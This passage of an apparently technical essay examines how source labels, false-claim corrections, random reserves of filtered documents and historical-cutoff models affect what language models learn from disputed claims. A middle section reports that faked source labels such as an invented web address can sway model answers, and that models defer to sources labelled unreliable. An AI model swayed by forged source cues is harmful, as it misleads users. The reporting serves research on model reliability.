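−Σ_t log p(x_t | m, x_1, …, x_{t−1})

For the last 10 percent of training, the model trains on ordinary text without addresses so that it can work without them later. A model trained without this step averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without addresses, compared with 55.7 after standard training and 56.7 with MeCo.

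That one-point gain equalled the benefit of training on 50 percent more text. MeCo also did slightly better than keeping only the 70 percent of documents that a quality filter rated best, which scored 56.0. Labelling documents can therefore work at least as well as dropping them, by the usual measures, although each score comes from a single training run. The addresses helped even after the researchers replaced them with meaningless codes, so a label doesn't have to indicate a source's credibility to be useful. This suggests that the addresses work mainly by showing which documents belong together.

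Later studies found smaller or less reliable gains. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with several kinds of label and tested them on nine benchmarks. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), added more detailed labels.

| Label during training | Worked examples in the test prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or 5 | 46.7 |
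| Full web address | 0 | 46.9 |
| Full web address | 5 | 47.8 |
| Quality score, three levels | 5 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, ten times finer | 5 | 47.3 |
| Web address and three-level quality score | 5 | 46.1 |
| MeCo's method | 5 | 46.7 |

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that full web addresses helped only when the test prompt included worked examples, and that MeCo's own recipe gave no gain. They used different data and tests, which may explain the discrepancy. Their quality scores measured educational value, not credibility, but the results are discouraging for a developer who plans to mark documents simply as "high", "medium" or "low" trust.

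*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the failures. The researchers trained models on strings of symbols from a family of artificial grammars, with labels that identified the grammar. Given the first 5 symbols of a string, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 percent of the time, and a model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, the two models succeeded at similar rates, 82 and 83 percent. The labelled model had relied on labels to identify the grammar, so it was worse at inferring the grammar from a short prompt.

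For a disputed claim, labels should help some users and not others. Suppose 95 textbook pages give the old answer and 5 pages from a specialist site give the new one. A model's answer to an unlabelled question is an average over the sources it might have come from:

p(answer | question) = Σ_m p(m | question) × p(answer | question, m)

A model that matched the frequencies exactly would still give the new answer only 5 percent of the time. If the prompt included the specialist site's address, the model would nearly always give the new answer. So the label keeps the claim available to someone who asks what that source says, but doesn't change the default answer. The benchmark studies above don't test this, because they use questions with settled answers.

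Labels could also make a model trust a source too much. This happened in experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, where the preference for reliable sources became noticeable at about a billion parameters. Labels are also easy to fake. Gao and colleagues improved their model's answers by putting an invented web address, factquizmaster.com, before the questions. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images judge news outlets, warns that people could exploit a source's identity to make false content seem credible or to suppress true content.

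Experiments with labels in prompts show that models use information about reliability inconsistently. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong answers from a source and varied the source's stated reliability. When the stated reliability rose from 20 to 90 percent, a Gemma model went from adopting 1.3 percent of the wrong answers to adopting 58.6 percent, while a Claude model went from 2.6 to 20.3 percent. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt said that the source was right 0 percent of the time. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise a topic from a reliable source and disregard an unreliable one. When the unreliable source was Reddit, it still influenced 60 to 79 percent of GPT-4o's summaries, depending on which reliable source accompanied it.

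Some developers use labels anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers put a line before each training text giving its type, language, domain and source.

A stronger kind of label marks a claim as false. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, fine-tuned four models on a mixture, about 5 percent of which was false claims with fact-checkers' corrections. The models then rejected 76 percent of 200 false claims that were not used in training, up from 46 percent. A model trained only on health claims did less well in other fields, rejecting 65 percent of false claims instead of 84.

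This test contained only false claims, so it can't show whether the models also became more likely to reject true ones that sound unusual. If fact-checkers wrongly mark an unorthodox claim as false, the method trains the model to reject it, which may suppress the claim more than leaving it out of the training data would. Raza and colleagues recommend using the method for clearly discredited claims and adding human oversight for contested ones.

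### A random reserve

The corrections so far need some sign that a document deserves attention: an early citation, an independent source, a passed check, or a user's request. A random reserve needs no such sign because the developer keeps a random sample of the documents that the filter would have dropped. Every kind of correct claim therefore has the same chance of being kept.

The idea has a precedent in web search. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) addressed the problem that nobody saw good new pages because popular pages filled the top of the results. It proposed filling about one place in ten with a random page that no user had visited yet, starting at the first or second result. In simulations of a community with 10,000 pages and 1,000 users, this raised the average quality of the pages people visited. Adding more randomness brought little extra benefit.

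They also ran a live test in which 962 volunteers rated jokes and quotations over 45 days. The site listed new items just below twentieth place for one group and ranked everything strictly by popularity for the other. The proportion of "funny" votes was about 60 percent higher in the first group. Because the new items all went to the same place in the list, this tested the value of promoting unseen items, not of randomness.

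Promotion works in search because good pages collect visits and rise, while the rest sink again. Training data has no such feedback. A model learns from a reserved document whether or not it is good, and the document's credibility score stays the same afterwards.

In the main case of the earlier estimate, the filter rejected 160 correct and 9,310 wrong heterodox claims, so a 10 percent reserve restores 16 correct claims and 931 wrong ones. The correct share of the heterodox claims in the corpus falls from 7.5 to 3.8 percent. The reserve restores 58 wrong claims for each correct one, the same ratio as restoring everything. The developer should therefore keep all the documents if the benefit of one correct claim outweighs the harm of 58 wrong ones; otherwise, the reserve does more harm than good.

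The reserve is more useful for measuring what the filter loses. If researchers checked all 947 claims and found 16 correct ones, the developer could estimate that the filter had lost about 160 correct claims, with a plausible range of roughly 90 to 260. The developer could also restore only the claims that pass a check. If the check passed 90 percent of the correct claims and 5 percent of the wrong ones, about 14 correct claims and 47 wrong ones would return, and the correct share of the corpus would rise to 9.2 percent. For claims that nobody can check yet, the developer could store the documents and look at them again in ten years.

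This takes a lot of work, because somebody has to check nearly a thousand claims to find 16. Specialists' opinions can't serve as the check, because these are by definition claims that most specialists reject. Pandey and colleagues found that promoting only unseen pages worked better than promoting pages at random. A curator could likewise draw the reserve from documents that few people have read, and leave out those that many have read and criticised. That would favour neglected work over famous dissent, which is more likely to pass a citation filter anyway.

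A developer could go further and give obscure sources more weight than well-known ones. If, in the main case, the documents that the filter would have rejected counted four times as much as the others, 1.8 percent of the heterodox text would be correct, slightly below the 2 percent in the unfiltered collection. More importantly, the corpus would contain nearly four times as much wrong heterodox text relative to everything else. Of these errors, the model would be most likely to learn those that form a well-organised theory, since models learn errors that agree with one another more readily than scattered ones.

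Reversing the weights would make sense if the credibility score favoured wrong claims, as a citation signal might if controversy attracts citations. But the gain would be small. If the filter kept 5 percent of correct claims and 10 percent of wrong ones, only 2.1 percent of the rejected documents would be correct, which is close to the share in the whole collection because most documents are rejected. Badoni and colleagues found that a mixture of central and peripheral websites did slightly better than a random selection, which supports including obscure sites more than it supports favouring them.

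### Testing the weights on past disputes

The effect of credibility weights on disputed claims could be measured directly with old text. Researchers would train two models on the same documents from before a certain date, and apply the weights to only one of them. They would then ask both models about disputes that later evidence settled. For each dispute, let

s = log [P(right answer) / P(wrong answer)]

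and subtract the unweighted model's s from the weighted model's. In disputes where the minority turned out to be right, a negative average difference would be the cost of the weights. Where the majority was right, a positive one would be their benefit.

Models trained on old text now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. That cutoff would suit a test on continental drift, which geologists were still debating at the time. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913.

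Both models can produce some information from after their cutoff dates. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to journals and other series that libraries had catalogued under the year of their first volume, so later volumes passed the date filter. Such leaks are uncommon. In a test on historical events, 0.3 to 0.6 percent of TypewriterLM's answers about events after 1913 showed some knowledge of them, depending on the version, as did up to 0.9 percent of Talkie's answers about events after 1930. But even a few leaks could spoil a test on disputes, because later documents tend to mention who was right.

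The models' poor memory is probably a bigger problem. The same test included questions about well-known events from before the cutoff, and a passing answer needed the correct year and some correct detail. The best version of TypewriterLM passed on 6.2 percent of them and Talkie on 34.5 percent. Models that fail on most well-known events are unlikely to know both sides of an obscure argument about ulcers, so finding no difference between two such models would mean little. Scanning errors are part of the cause. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventionally scanned text was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

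The researchers would also have to calculate the weights from citations and reputations as they stood before the cutoff, because today's citation counts would reveal which side won. The old models should answer without conversational training from modern AI systems, because that can introduce later ideas. Talkie's developers used Claude models for part of that training and acknowledge that it influenced the results. No experiment can restore work that publishers didn't print or librarians didn't keep. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, so such work is missing from both sides of the comparison.

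Nobody appears to have run this test. Levine and colleagues built what they call a modern twin of Talkie, but the two models differ in the era of their text, not in their credibility weights. Luo and colleagues say they did not systematically study how the mixture of sources affects their model. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie with GPT-5.5 to see whether talking to a model from the past changes people's views of it. They note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date, so the results of even this simpler comparison have several possible explanations.

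A more recent cutoff might be a better place to start. Luo and colleagues mention several families of models with a separate version for each year between 2000 and 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Text from those years is mostly digital, which avoids scanning errors, and citation databases show how many citations each paper had at the time. The disputes could come from trials of established medical practices, like those Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted. Researchers could include every such trial published after a model's cutoff, whatever its result, to avoid choosing only the famous reversals. They could then measure how much the weights help when a trial confirmed a practice and how much they hurt when it overturned one.
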